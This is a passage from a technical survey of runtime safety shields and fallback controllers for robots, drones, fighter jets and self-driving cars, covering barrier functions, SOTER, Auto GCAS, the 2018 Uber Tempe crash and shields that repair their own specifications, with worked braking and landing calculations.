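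Agarwal states that the barrier guarantee holds only for a stationary obstacle under ideal conditions, and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. The program does not account for the obstacle's movement between updates. With α = 10 and 20 commands a second, it also lets h shrink by about half from one command to the next. If no command satisfies all five conditions, the shield lets the original command through, leaving the robot unprotected in some of the most dangerous situations. The shield by Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop instead.

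Park and colleagues also rely on a learned signal to decide which object the shield should ignore. Based on four runs, they chose which part of the network supplies that signal. If the signal points to the wrong object, the shield stops protecting that object, even if the barrier calculation is accurate. When no object clearly stands out, the shield treats all of them as obstacles, which is safer but may prevent the robot from picking anything up.

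Other systems learn the barrier function itself. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot handling an open bag whose contents can spill, a danger that is hard to express as a distance. A neural network is trained to estimate from camera images how close the robot is to a spill, and the shield uses this estimate as h. Without a shield, the robot always spilled the bag. A switching shield based on the same estimate lifted the bag the least but allowed little movement along the table. A learned h can cover dangers that nobody has written down as a formula, but the barrier theorem applies only if the estimate is correct, and there is no proof that it is.

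## Deciding when an aircraft must land or pull up

A car or robot arm can usually make itself safe by stopping. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback manoeuvre that it can fly from its current height and speed and that ends somewhere safe. Drones can hover and fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but both use up fuel or charge, so the aircraft eventually has to land. In Hobbs and colleagues' model, by contrast, a spacecraft approaching another can drift into an ellipse around it and stay there indefinitely without using its engines.

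A *recoverable* fallback, such as pulling out of a dive, hands control back when the danger has passed. A *terminal* fallback, such as a parachute, stays in control until the flight is over, so a false alarm ends the mission. Recoverable fallbacks need a rule for when to return control. Hobbs and colleagues call a shield *unlatched* if it does so as soon as the alarm clears, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition. An unlatched shield is more prone to chattering.

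### Why predicting a crash is not enough

A shield that looks a fixed time ahead can act too late, as the two-second rule can on the simulated highway. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this for shields that predict the main controller's flight and switch to the fallback if the prediction ends in a crash. If an aircraft must start pulling out of a dive at least 6 seconds before it would hit the ground, a shield that looks 4 seconds ahead switches too late.

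The shield should instead switch before the aircraft leaves the *recoverable set*, the states from which this particular fallback will keep it safe. This rule is safe but can be too cautious. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the main controller always returns to safety from a state in which the fallback would crash the aircraft. The shield has to forbid that state anyway, because it cannot rely on the main controller.

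### A drone with three shields

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework for robots with a main controller, a fallback and a *decision module* that chooses between them. They used it for a drone that patrols a city. The programmer supplies a safe region and a smaller inner region, and the decision module applies these rules every Δ seconds:

- If the main controller is flying and any possible commands could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ, the fallback takes over.
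- If the fallback is flying and the drone is in the inner region, the main controller takes over.
- Otherwise, the same controller carries on.

The calculation allows for every command the drone can carry out, so the programmer doesn't need to know how the main controller works. It covers the next two periods because the fallback also runs at intervals and needs time to act.

Suppose a drone flies at up to 5 metres per second, can stop almost instantly and has a decision module that runs every 0.2 seconds. It can cover 2 metres in two periods, so the fallback controller takes over within 2 metres of a wall. If the module ran once a second, this distance would be 10 metres, and the drone could no longer use its main controller in a narrow street. Desai and colleagues point out that a short period has a disadvantage too, because the drone may switch between the two controllers more often.

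The programmer has to establish four conditions:

1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds and control the same outputs.
2. From anywhere in the safe region, the fallback keeps the drone in that region forever.
3. From anywhere in the safe region, the fallback eventually brings the drone into the inner region and keeps it there for at least Δ.
4. From anywhere in the inner region, no commands can take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ.

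Desai and colleagues prove that a drone meeting these conditions never leaves the safe region. While the main controller is flying, the drone cannot leave the region before the next check, and the fallback takes over if the drone could leave before the check after that. The third condition guarantees that the main controller eventually regains control, which isn't needed for safety. The fourth ensures that it then keeps control for at least one period.

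The patrol drone has three such modules. The obstacle module protects the software that steers the drone from one waypoint to the next. Its main controller is a standard autopilot that flies fast but sometimes overshoots into obstacles. Its fallback is a slower controller that the researchers computed with a tool for provably safe flight. On a test course, the drone averaged 10 seconds with the main controller alone, 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with the shield.

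The planning module checks the waypoints. Desai and colleagues inserted bugs into a route planner so that some of its routes ran into obstacles, which the drone would have hit even with a perfect steering controller. The battery module lands the drone before it runs out of charge. Each module controls different outputs, so the three proofs combine into a proof for the whole drone. Desai and colleagues leave open what to do when one module's guarantee requires another module to switch at the same time.

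Desai and colleagues simulated 104 hours of drone flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. A fallback prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the main controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback in time. These crashes do not disprove the theorem, because the software had broken its first condition. The researchers believed that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent them, but had not yet tested one.

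They also flew the software on a real drone, a 3DR Iris, but give no separate crash figures for those flights. They assumed no wind, stationary obstacles at known positions and accurate information about the drone's state.

### How much charge to keep for landing

The battery module lands the drone if the most charge it could use in the next 2Δ seconds would leave too little to land. The main controller regains control only when the battery is above 85%, so the drone must land and recharge before it can fly again.

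Desai and colleagues define the safe region for the battery as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this breaks their second condition, because a drone at 100 metres with 1% charge is in the safe region but can no longer land. The switching rule avoids such states by reserving enough charge to land. The safe region should therefore contain only states with at least that much charge.

The numbers in this example do not come from the study. A drone is at a height of 100 metres, descends at 2 metres per second, can climb at 3 metres per second and uses 0.2% of its charge per second. The shield checks the battery every 5 seconds. Landing immediately would take 50 seconds and use 10% of the charge. But if the shield waits for the next check, the main controller could first climb to 115 metres, and landing from there takes 57.5 seconds. Including the 5-second wait, the battery must last 62.5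 seconds, so the drone has to start landing before its charge falls below 12.5%.

In general, the threshold is r·(Δ + (h + cΔ)/s), where r is the charge used per second, h the height, c the climbing speed and s the descent speed. The drone in the example would touch down with an empty battery, so a real drone would need a reserve above this threshold. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

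| Situation | Flight time to allow for | Land below |
|---|---|---|
| Calm air, landing starts at the next check at the latest | 62.5 s | 12.5% |
| Landing may start one period later | 75 s | 15% |
| Rising air and gusts | 83 s | 25% |
| Calm air, nearest usable site 300 m away | 127.5 s | 25.5% |
| Wind and a distant site | 195 s | 58.5% |

The second row corresponds to looking two periods ahead, as SOTER does. The extra 2.5 percentage points allow for the kind of delay that caused the simulated crashes.

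In the third row, air rising at half a metre per second slows the descent to 1.5 metres per second and speeds up the climb to 3.5. The motors also work harder to hold the drone steady, which raises consumption to 0.3% per second.

In the fourth row, the ground below is blocked, so the drone flies to another site at 5 metres per second. It might fly 25 metres in the wrong direction before the next check, so it has to allow for a flight of 325 metres. The last row adds a wind of 2 metres per second blowing away from the site. The wind slows the drone to 3 metres per second towards the site and lets the main controller carry it 35 metres further away before the next check. More than half of the battery must then stay in reserve, although none of these conditions is extreme.

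Desai and colleagues use a simpler rule that always reserves enough charge to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. If that were 200 metres in this example, the drone would have to land once its charge fell below 22%, even when hovering at 10 metres, where 6% would be enough. Their rule wastes charge, but engineers can calculate the threshold before the flight, and the drone doesn't need to measure its height to apply it.

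A landing is also harder to predict than a short braking manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the fallback gets longer. This landing takes about a minute, compared with a few seconds for a car's emergency stop, and the wind can change in that time.

### Reaching the ground safely

Most shields keep a machine away from obstacles, but a landing shield must let it touch the ground gently. The braking calculation for a car approaching a wall needs only a small change. If a drone can slow its descent at a rate a and survive a touchdown at speed v₀, its descent speed v at height h must satisfy v² ≤ v₀² + 2ah. With v₀ = 1 metre per second and a = 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 5 metres per second at a height of 6 metres. A shield could enforce this limit on a neural network that flies the descent, again allowing for the distance covered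 before the next check.

Landing on a moving platform is harder. If a ship's deck can rise at 0.6 metres per second, the drone must descend at no more than 0.4 metres per second in the last moments to keep the impact speed at or below 1 metre per second. If the deck can rise at more than 1 metre per second, no descent is safe in the worst case. The designers would then need a model that predicts the deck's movement, stronger landing gear or a platform in calmer water.

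People below can make landing unsafe even when the drone has plenty of charge. At 1.6 metres per second, the speed that designers assume for people near robot arms, someone could walk 80 metres during a 50-second descent. Requiring an empty circle with a radius of 80 metres would rule out most places in a city. The drone could instead start its descent and check for people again lower down. From a height of 5 metres, it needs 2.5 seconds to land, during which a person could cover only 4 metres.

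This second check is useful only if the drone can stop its descent and wait. A one-minute wait uses another 12% of the battery, so allowing for it would raise the threshold in calm air from 12.5% to 24.5%. When that reserve runs out, the drone has to come down even if someone is standing below. Designers therefore need to decide in advance whether it should land there anyway, glide or fly to a worse site, or release a parachute.

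A trusted landing controller can also serve as the fallback for an unproven one. Desai and colleagues cite a case study from 2000 in which Seto and colleagues developed such a controller to land an F-16 fighter jet automatically.

### Learning when to open a parachute

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to decide when a six-rotor drone should turn off its rotors and open a parachute. The drone had to follow a planned path inside a box-shaped geofence. The researchers set the simulator's random winds so that, without a shield, the drone left the box in about a quarter of flights.

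The simplest rule opens the parachute whenever the drone is within a fixed distance of the fence, whether the drone is flying along the fence or straight at it. The learned rule also uses the drone's speed in each direction and the wind. It calculates one weighted sum of these values for continuing and another for opening the parachute, using learned weights, and picks the option with the higher total. Lazarus and colleagues chose this form over a neural network because people can inspect and check it more easily. The simulator has more than 250 variables, but the rule uses only eight measurements and an indicator of whether the parachute is already open.

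During training, the program lost 1 point for leaving the box and α points for opening the parachute. If the parachute always works and future penalties count in full, opening it loses fewer points on average when the chance of leaving the box without it exceeds α. With α = 0.1, for example, the program should accept a risk of up to 10%. The penalty acts much like the risk threshold of a probabilistic shield.

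A terminal fallback also makes training harder, because a single random action can end the flight. If the program picks at random between the two options in 1% of its decisions, it has a 92% chance of opening the parachute by accident within 500 decisions, so few training flights would complete the mission. In early attempts, the program learned to open the parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting training with flights controlled by the fixed-distance rule.

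The learned rule consistently led to fewer departures from the box than the fixed-distance rule for the same number of parachute openings. Lazarus and colleagues present this result as a curve without exact figures, and only for simulated flights. Their simplified parachute adds only vertical drag, but a real parachute also drifts with the wind. If it falls at 5 metres per second from a height of 100 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second, it lands 160 metres away, possibly outside the fence. A rule trained on the simplified model might therefore open the parachute in the wrong place.

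Miller and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch, but with a recoverable fallback and a crash penalty large enough to make the best strategy safe. If each action earns at most r, rewards are multiplied by γ for each step of delay, and a crash would happen within n steps, a penalty of r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) is enough. This penalty outweighs the most any run can earn, r/(1 − γ), even if the crash comes at the last step. With r = 1, γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500.

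This argument assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely sequence of events. With a 1% event at each of 400 steps, that could multiply the penalty by 10⁸⁰⁰, making it too large to be useful for training. The theorem also applies only to the best possible strategy, which training may not find.

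The evidence that the learned switch is safe comes from tests. In simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, it never caused a collision, even from starting positions that were not in its training data, while shields that only predicted collisions sometimes failed. The learned switch also kept the main controller active more of the time in most scenarios, often by more than 50%, though a prediction-based shield did better in two.

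### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the main controller. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying into the ground causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground.

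The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over now, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this path with a digital terrain map that includes an added safety margin. If the path would touch the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Because it predicts the fallback, it avoids the error that Miller and colleagues describe. A fixed manoeuvre is also quick to calculate and familiar to pilots, who train to recover in the same way.

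The system must act early enough to save the aircraft but late enough not to interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues give its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, so a more cautious shield could save fewer lives.

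To define an unnecessary intervention, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured each recovery by its *time available*, which is zero if the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available.

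The system has little room for error. For example, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height per second. If it needs one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 g at constant speed, it loses about 630 metres before levelling out. The system has to act above 630 metres to avoid the ground, but below about 890 metres to avoid annoying the pilot. Errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within this 260-metre range.

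*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that such interventions should be "timely and aggressive", and proposes using a barrier function to achieve this. Barrier functions more often make interventions early and gentle, as in the F-16 tests by Singletary and colleagues. Car passengers might prefer early, gentle interventions, but a pilot practising low-level attacks probably would not.

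Auto GCAS must not activate during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. It also stays inactive if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre or if a part it depends on has failed. For low-level flying, pilots can choose a smaller safety margin, which reduces protection.

### Test flights and saves

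The system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If these had been random trials, we could be 99% confident that the system fails in fewer than 0.28% of cases. But test pilots choose their dives in advance, so the figure may not apply to every emergency.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS made its first save within months of entering service, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep attack on a ground target moments before impact. Hobbs and colleagues describe another save over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and over 400 knots, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered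 less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated these figures in December 2026. The total may be out of date, because the company's page still describes plans for 2019 and 2020 as upcoming. Even so, a pilot who has lost consciousness in a dive is unlikely to recover in time, so cases like the one in Arizona are strong evidence that the system saves lives.

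A count of saves leaves out the cases in which the system failed to act. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground. If such crashes account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, which is Weber's figure, the system would prevent almost three quarters of the total. The estimate applies only to aircraft that have the system and pilots who leave it on.

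Auto GCAS can be difficult to install on older aircraft. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force asked the US Air Force to speed up installation. But the aircraft have analogue flight computers, which engineers must first convert to partly digital ones. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the conversion has delayed completion from 2026 to 2028. The United States released the new flight software for testing in July 2026. Israel is also about to install the system on its F-16s, under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

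### Other aircraft in the air and on the ground

Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding a mountain because the other aircraft can move. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, a related system for fighters, considers nine escape manoeuvres, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A shield with several manoeuvres can wait until only one still works, then use it. This reduces unnecessary interventions but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

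Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, and its successor, ACAS X, does the same. Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant speed and direction. When two aircraft at the same height are 30 seconds from meeting, one that climbs at 7.5 metres per second gains 225 metres of separation if the other stays level, but none if the other climbs at the same rate. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to aircraft that change their motion by treating the encounter as a game, as shield synthesis does. The proofs still depend on pilots following the advice in time.

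According to Miller and colleagues, run-time assurance has also let engineers try out learning-based systems for taxiing and experimental systems for avoiding other aircraft and docking spacecraft. A taxiing aircraft can use the same fallback as a car and brake to a stop, but during take-off this works only up to a certain speed. For example, a hypothetical aircraft that accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s² can stop on a 2,500-metre runway if it brakes before reaching about 83 metres per second. Above that speed, it would run off the end of the runway if it braked, so the fallback must be to continue the take-off.

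## Wrong sensor data, wrong models and unsafe fallbacks

The take-off rule fails if the airspeed reading is wrong, if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, or if an engine has failed and the aircraft cannot continue. Every shield similarly depends on accurate sensor data, a correct model and a safe fallback. Crashes in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023 show how these conditions can fail in traffic. Accounts of the crashes describe ordinary emergency software, not formally derived shields, but the same faults would defeat a shield too.

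### A pedestrian the software never recognized

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

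| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
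| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the record of her sideways movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

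The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

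After the delay, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If that was not enough to prevent a collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own limits. At 1.2 seconds before the collision, it was about 22 metres away. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard from there, after a lag of 0.2 seconds, would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 miles per hour.

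The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off because Uber's software disabled it while driving the car. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked on a dark road.

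A shield that received the same predictions would have treated the road as clear until it was too late to stop. It could have prevented the crash if its specification had assumed that an unrecognized object can move like any road user. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second would then have to slow down for every unrecognized bush or rubbish bin within 7 metres of its path. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it takes about 3.4 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second covers almost 7 metres in that time.

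A less demanding specification would require the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to check the car's plan against every class recently assigned to the object. The past positions alone would have shown that the pedestrian was walking towards the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep past positions, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften an impact.

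### Planning for what the sensors might have missed

A shield can handle incomplete information by storing every state consistent with its observations and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them, as the delay-resilient shield does for old observations. If a pedestrian disappears from view 3 metres from the car's path and can walk at 2 metres per second, the shield must treat the path as possibly occupied 1.5 seconds later. Software that deletes lost objects would immediately treat the whole road as clear. When a new observation shows that part of the road is empty, the shield discards the states that place the pedestrian there.

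*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding a good strategy under partial observation is hard, and that some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. But a shield can work without the best strategy by allowing only a smaller set of actions that are certain to be safe, and researchers have computed such shields for nontrivial examples. These shields may also block many safe actions.

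This method works only if the stored set contains the true state. In Tempe, the software considered three possibilities: a stationary object, a vehicle in the next lane and a bicycle in the next lane. A shield that checked all three would still not have accounted for a woman walking across the road.

Measurement errors are easier to handle because their size can be bounded. Suppose a car moves at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the measured distance can be wrong by 2 metres and the measured speed by half a metre per second, the shield must assume a speed of 20.5 metres per second and an obstacle 2 metres closer than measured. The car then has to start braking at a measured distance of about 44 metres. The extra 4 metres allow for inaccurate measurements, but not for an obstacle that the sensors miss entirely.

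For a neural network that processes camera images, engineers have to estimate the error limits from data. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that such a network pass on its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable. If those conditions do not hold, it should report "unknown" instead of a confident guess. They present this as a research agenda and do not test how much it would improve safety.

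*Conformal prediction* derives error limits from examples with known answers. Engineers might choose the limit that contains 99% of the errors in those examples. It should then contain about 99% of future errors, provided that the new situations resemble the old ones. A shield that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so about 360 of them would use a measurement whose error exceeds the limit. A proof that treats the limit as certain does not cover these cases, which may come in clusters, for instance when low sun blinds a camera for several seconds.

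### Brakes, tyres and software that change

A shield tries to interfere as little as possible, so it may let a car continue until the last moment at which braking still works. This leaves no reserve if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. If the shield assumes a deceleration b but the car achieves only b′, the car reaches the obstacle at a speed of

v·√(1 − b′/b).

The table applies this formula to a car that starts braking from 20 metres per second.

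| Share of the assumed braking that the car achieves | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 m/s |
| 90% | 6.3 m/s |
| 75% | 10.0 m/s |
| 50% | 14.1 m/s |

A 10% loss of braking deceleration, which a driver might not notice, turns a guaranteed stop into a collision at 23 kilometres per hour. Worn brakes, a heavy load or a wet road could each cause this.

Poor grip is also difficult to detect in advance. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared shows only that the road provides at least that much grip. The car would slow the same way on a road that could support 8 metres per second squared as on one that could support only 3. The difference may appear only in an emergency stop, when the shield has already let the car get too close to stop on the more slippery road. Always assuming the lower value would avoid this, but at 20 metres per second the shield would have to allow 67 metres for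 stopping instead of 25.

A software update can invalidate the model without any physical change. If an update delays the brake command by a tenth of a second, a car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres further before it slows down. With no spare stopping distance and brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 metres per second. An update could also change what a command does, as with the simulated highway's "brake" command that sometimes made the car accelerate.

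Stolz and colleagues proposed linking the shield to the engineering models of the machine, so that a change in those models automatically updates the shield. They trained five controllers for a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal among ten round obstacles. They then varied the vehicle's maximum braking force from 25% to 175% of its original value, and its mass from 40% to 160%. They ran each controller 100 times at each setting.

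With the old shield, the vehicle collided mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. At a quarter of the original braking force, it needed four times the stopping distance that the shield allowed for. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When they were strong, it restricted the controller less, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Retraining the controller made little further difference in most settings, though the researchers expect it to matter more for complicated machines.

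In these tests, the shield received the exact new mass and braking force, and the simulation had no noise. The method therefore protects against engineers forgetting to update the shield after a change they know about, but it does not detect a worn brake that nobody has measured. Designers can also make a shield robust to a range of values, but Stolz and colleagues point out that the range has to be narrow, because allowing for large changes would make the shield too cautious.

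### Repairing a rule after an assumption fails

People can also move in ways the model excludes. A model that limits pedestrians to walking speed does not cover someone whom another car has just thrown across the road. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) developed a shield that changes its own specification when it observes something its assumptions rule out (*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*).

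The main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high, but must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the original shield has no correct action.

A monitor pauses normal operation when it detects such a violation. A learning program weakens the assumptions so that they permit what just happened. A synthesis program then checks whether any controller could still obey all the rules. If none could, the learning program weakens the rules as well, and the synthesis program computes a new shield. For the pump, the new rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane.

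Even this rule cannot ensure that the water eventually goes down, because the methane might never clear. The researchers had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. The synthesis program revealed the need for this assumption by reporting that no controller could succeed without it.

Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers while the original assumption held, then tested them in a mine where it did not. With a fixed shield that enforced both rules, the controllers complied throughout training but failed in every test. With the adaptive shield, they complied in every test and earned almost the same reward. Complying here means obeying the repaired rules, because the original ones were impossible to obey.

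The researchers also tested both shields in the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must rescue divers without running out of oxygen. Once the oxygen fell to a certain level, it drained twice as fast. The fixed shield failed in essentially every test, while the adaptive one always preserved the oxygen supply by dropping the requirement to reach some of the divers.

The repair procedure provably produces rules that a controller can follow and that are no stricter than the old ones, but the proof does not show that it gives up the least important duty. In a mine, it matters whether the machine allows a flood or an explosion, and on a road, a vehicle might have to choose which of two people to protect. Designers could rank these duties in advance and let the program weaken only the lower ones, but they would have to anticipate the conflicts.

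Delay is also a problem for vehicles, because the monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated learning and synthesis can be slow. A pump can tolerate this delay, but a car moving at 20 metres per second needs a fallback until the learning and synthesis finish. The method also requires a finite list of states, so applying it to continuous motion would bring back the rounding problems of a grid.

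### When no action is safe

When separate shields handle separate hazards, each can have a safe action even though no single action is safe against all the hazards. For example, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. One pedestrian stands in its path 14 metres ahead, and a second will step into the path 8 metres ahead in 1.1 seconds. If the car brakes, it will stop 2 metres before the first pedestrian, but it will still be crossing the second one's route when she steps out. If it holds its speed, all 4.5 metres of the car will pass the second pedestrian in time, but it will then hit the first.

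A single shield for both pedestrians would keep the car from entering this situation, but it would usually need too many states. A solution that needs fewer states is to require every shield to keep the same action safe at all times, such as full braking, so that the shields always have at least one action in common. In the example, the car would have to be able to stop within 8 metres, which limits its speed to 9.8 metres per second. The drawback is that the car may never rely on getting past someone before they reach its path. Cano Córdoba similarly explains that his parking shields did not conflict in the experiments because, at low speeds, full braking is typically safe wherever the pedestrians are.

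A car can also leave the safe region because the model was wrong. The shield then needs a rule for states its proof does not cover, and a yes-or-no specification such as "never crash" does not supply one. If a crash is unavoidable, every action violates that specification, so under it accelerating is no worse than braking. Uber's software had a similar gap, because it did not brake hard when it could no longer avoid the collision. A better specification would add that the car must minimize impact speed when a crash is unavoidable.

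Designers can choose a *fixed fallback*, such as full braking, or have the shield calculate the *least-bad action*. A fixed fallback is simple, and engineers can test it thoroughly in advance. It also does not depend on the model that has just failed. But it can be wrong in some situations, such as on a railway crossing, where stopping may be more dangerous than driving on.

The least-bad action can take the situation into account, but the shield usually calculates it with the same model. That is reasonable when a gust has pushed a drone out of its safe region and the model still describes how the drone flies, but less so when a car is sliding because the model overestimates its grip.

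The result also depends on what the designers choose to minimize. Suppose swerving has a 10% chance of avoiding a collision but otherwise leads to an impact at 15 metres per second, while braking always leads to an impact at 5 metres per second. A shield that minimizes the probability of a collision would swerve. But the average impact energy is about eight times higher for swerving, so a shield that minimizes injuries would probably brake. For most cars, full braking seems the better default, because it reduces the impact speed even if the shield's estimate of the obstacle's position is wrong.

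### False alarms and emergency braking

Full braking can cause harm even when there is no obstacle. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end crashes. It is unclear from these figures how many followed unnecessary braking, but they show that traffic behind a test car is a danger.

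Even a very reliable detector causes false alarms if it runs often enough. If a shield checks ten times a second and one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Across 1,000 cars in constant use, that is about 36 times an hour.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second makes such a stop, braking at 8 metres per second squared and coming to rest after 25 metres. A driver 20 metres behind at the same speed, who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, needs 55 metres to stop but has only 45, and hits the car. The shield's braking created the emergency, although the driver was also following too closely.

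Uber tried to prevent false stops by waiting for confirmation of a hazard before braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that could stop in 25 metres needs 45 if it waits one second. A compromise is to brake at 4 metres per second squared during that second, then brake fully if the hazard is still there, which brings the stopping distance to 34 metres. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed only to 16 metres per second, and the driver behind has time to react.

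A specification could therefore require moderate braking at the first detection and full braking only after confirmation. This would make false alarms less dangerous but add 9 metres to the stopping distance in every real emergency. The shield would have to allow for those metres, so it would intervene earlier. Passengers would also feel a brief slowdown at every false alarm.

### Stopping in a traffic lane

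A justified stop can also leave a car in a dangerous place. Suppose a driver comes round a highway bend at 30 metres per second and sees the stopped car 100 metres ahead. With a 2-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs 135 metres to stop, and so hits the stopped car at about 20 metres per second. A proof that counts every standstill as safe does not cover this collision.

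In city traffic, other vehicles are slower, but a stationary car can block an ambulance or a fire engine. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, already had a tense relationship with San Francisco before its serious crash in October 2023. Its cars had been involved in many incidents, especially ones that interfered with emergency responders or caused congestion.

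A stricter specification would require the fallback to end somewhere a stationary car is safe, such as a hard shoulder or a parking space, but the car would have to keep driving until it got there. If the next suitable place is 500 metres away, the trip takes 50 seconds at 10 metres per second, while a stop in the lane might take three. During the trip, the car relies on its sensors, map and steering, and a fault in one of them may be the reason it has to stop. In the Cruise crash, a manoeuvre intended to get the car out of the way caused further injury.

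### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

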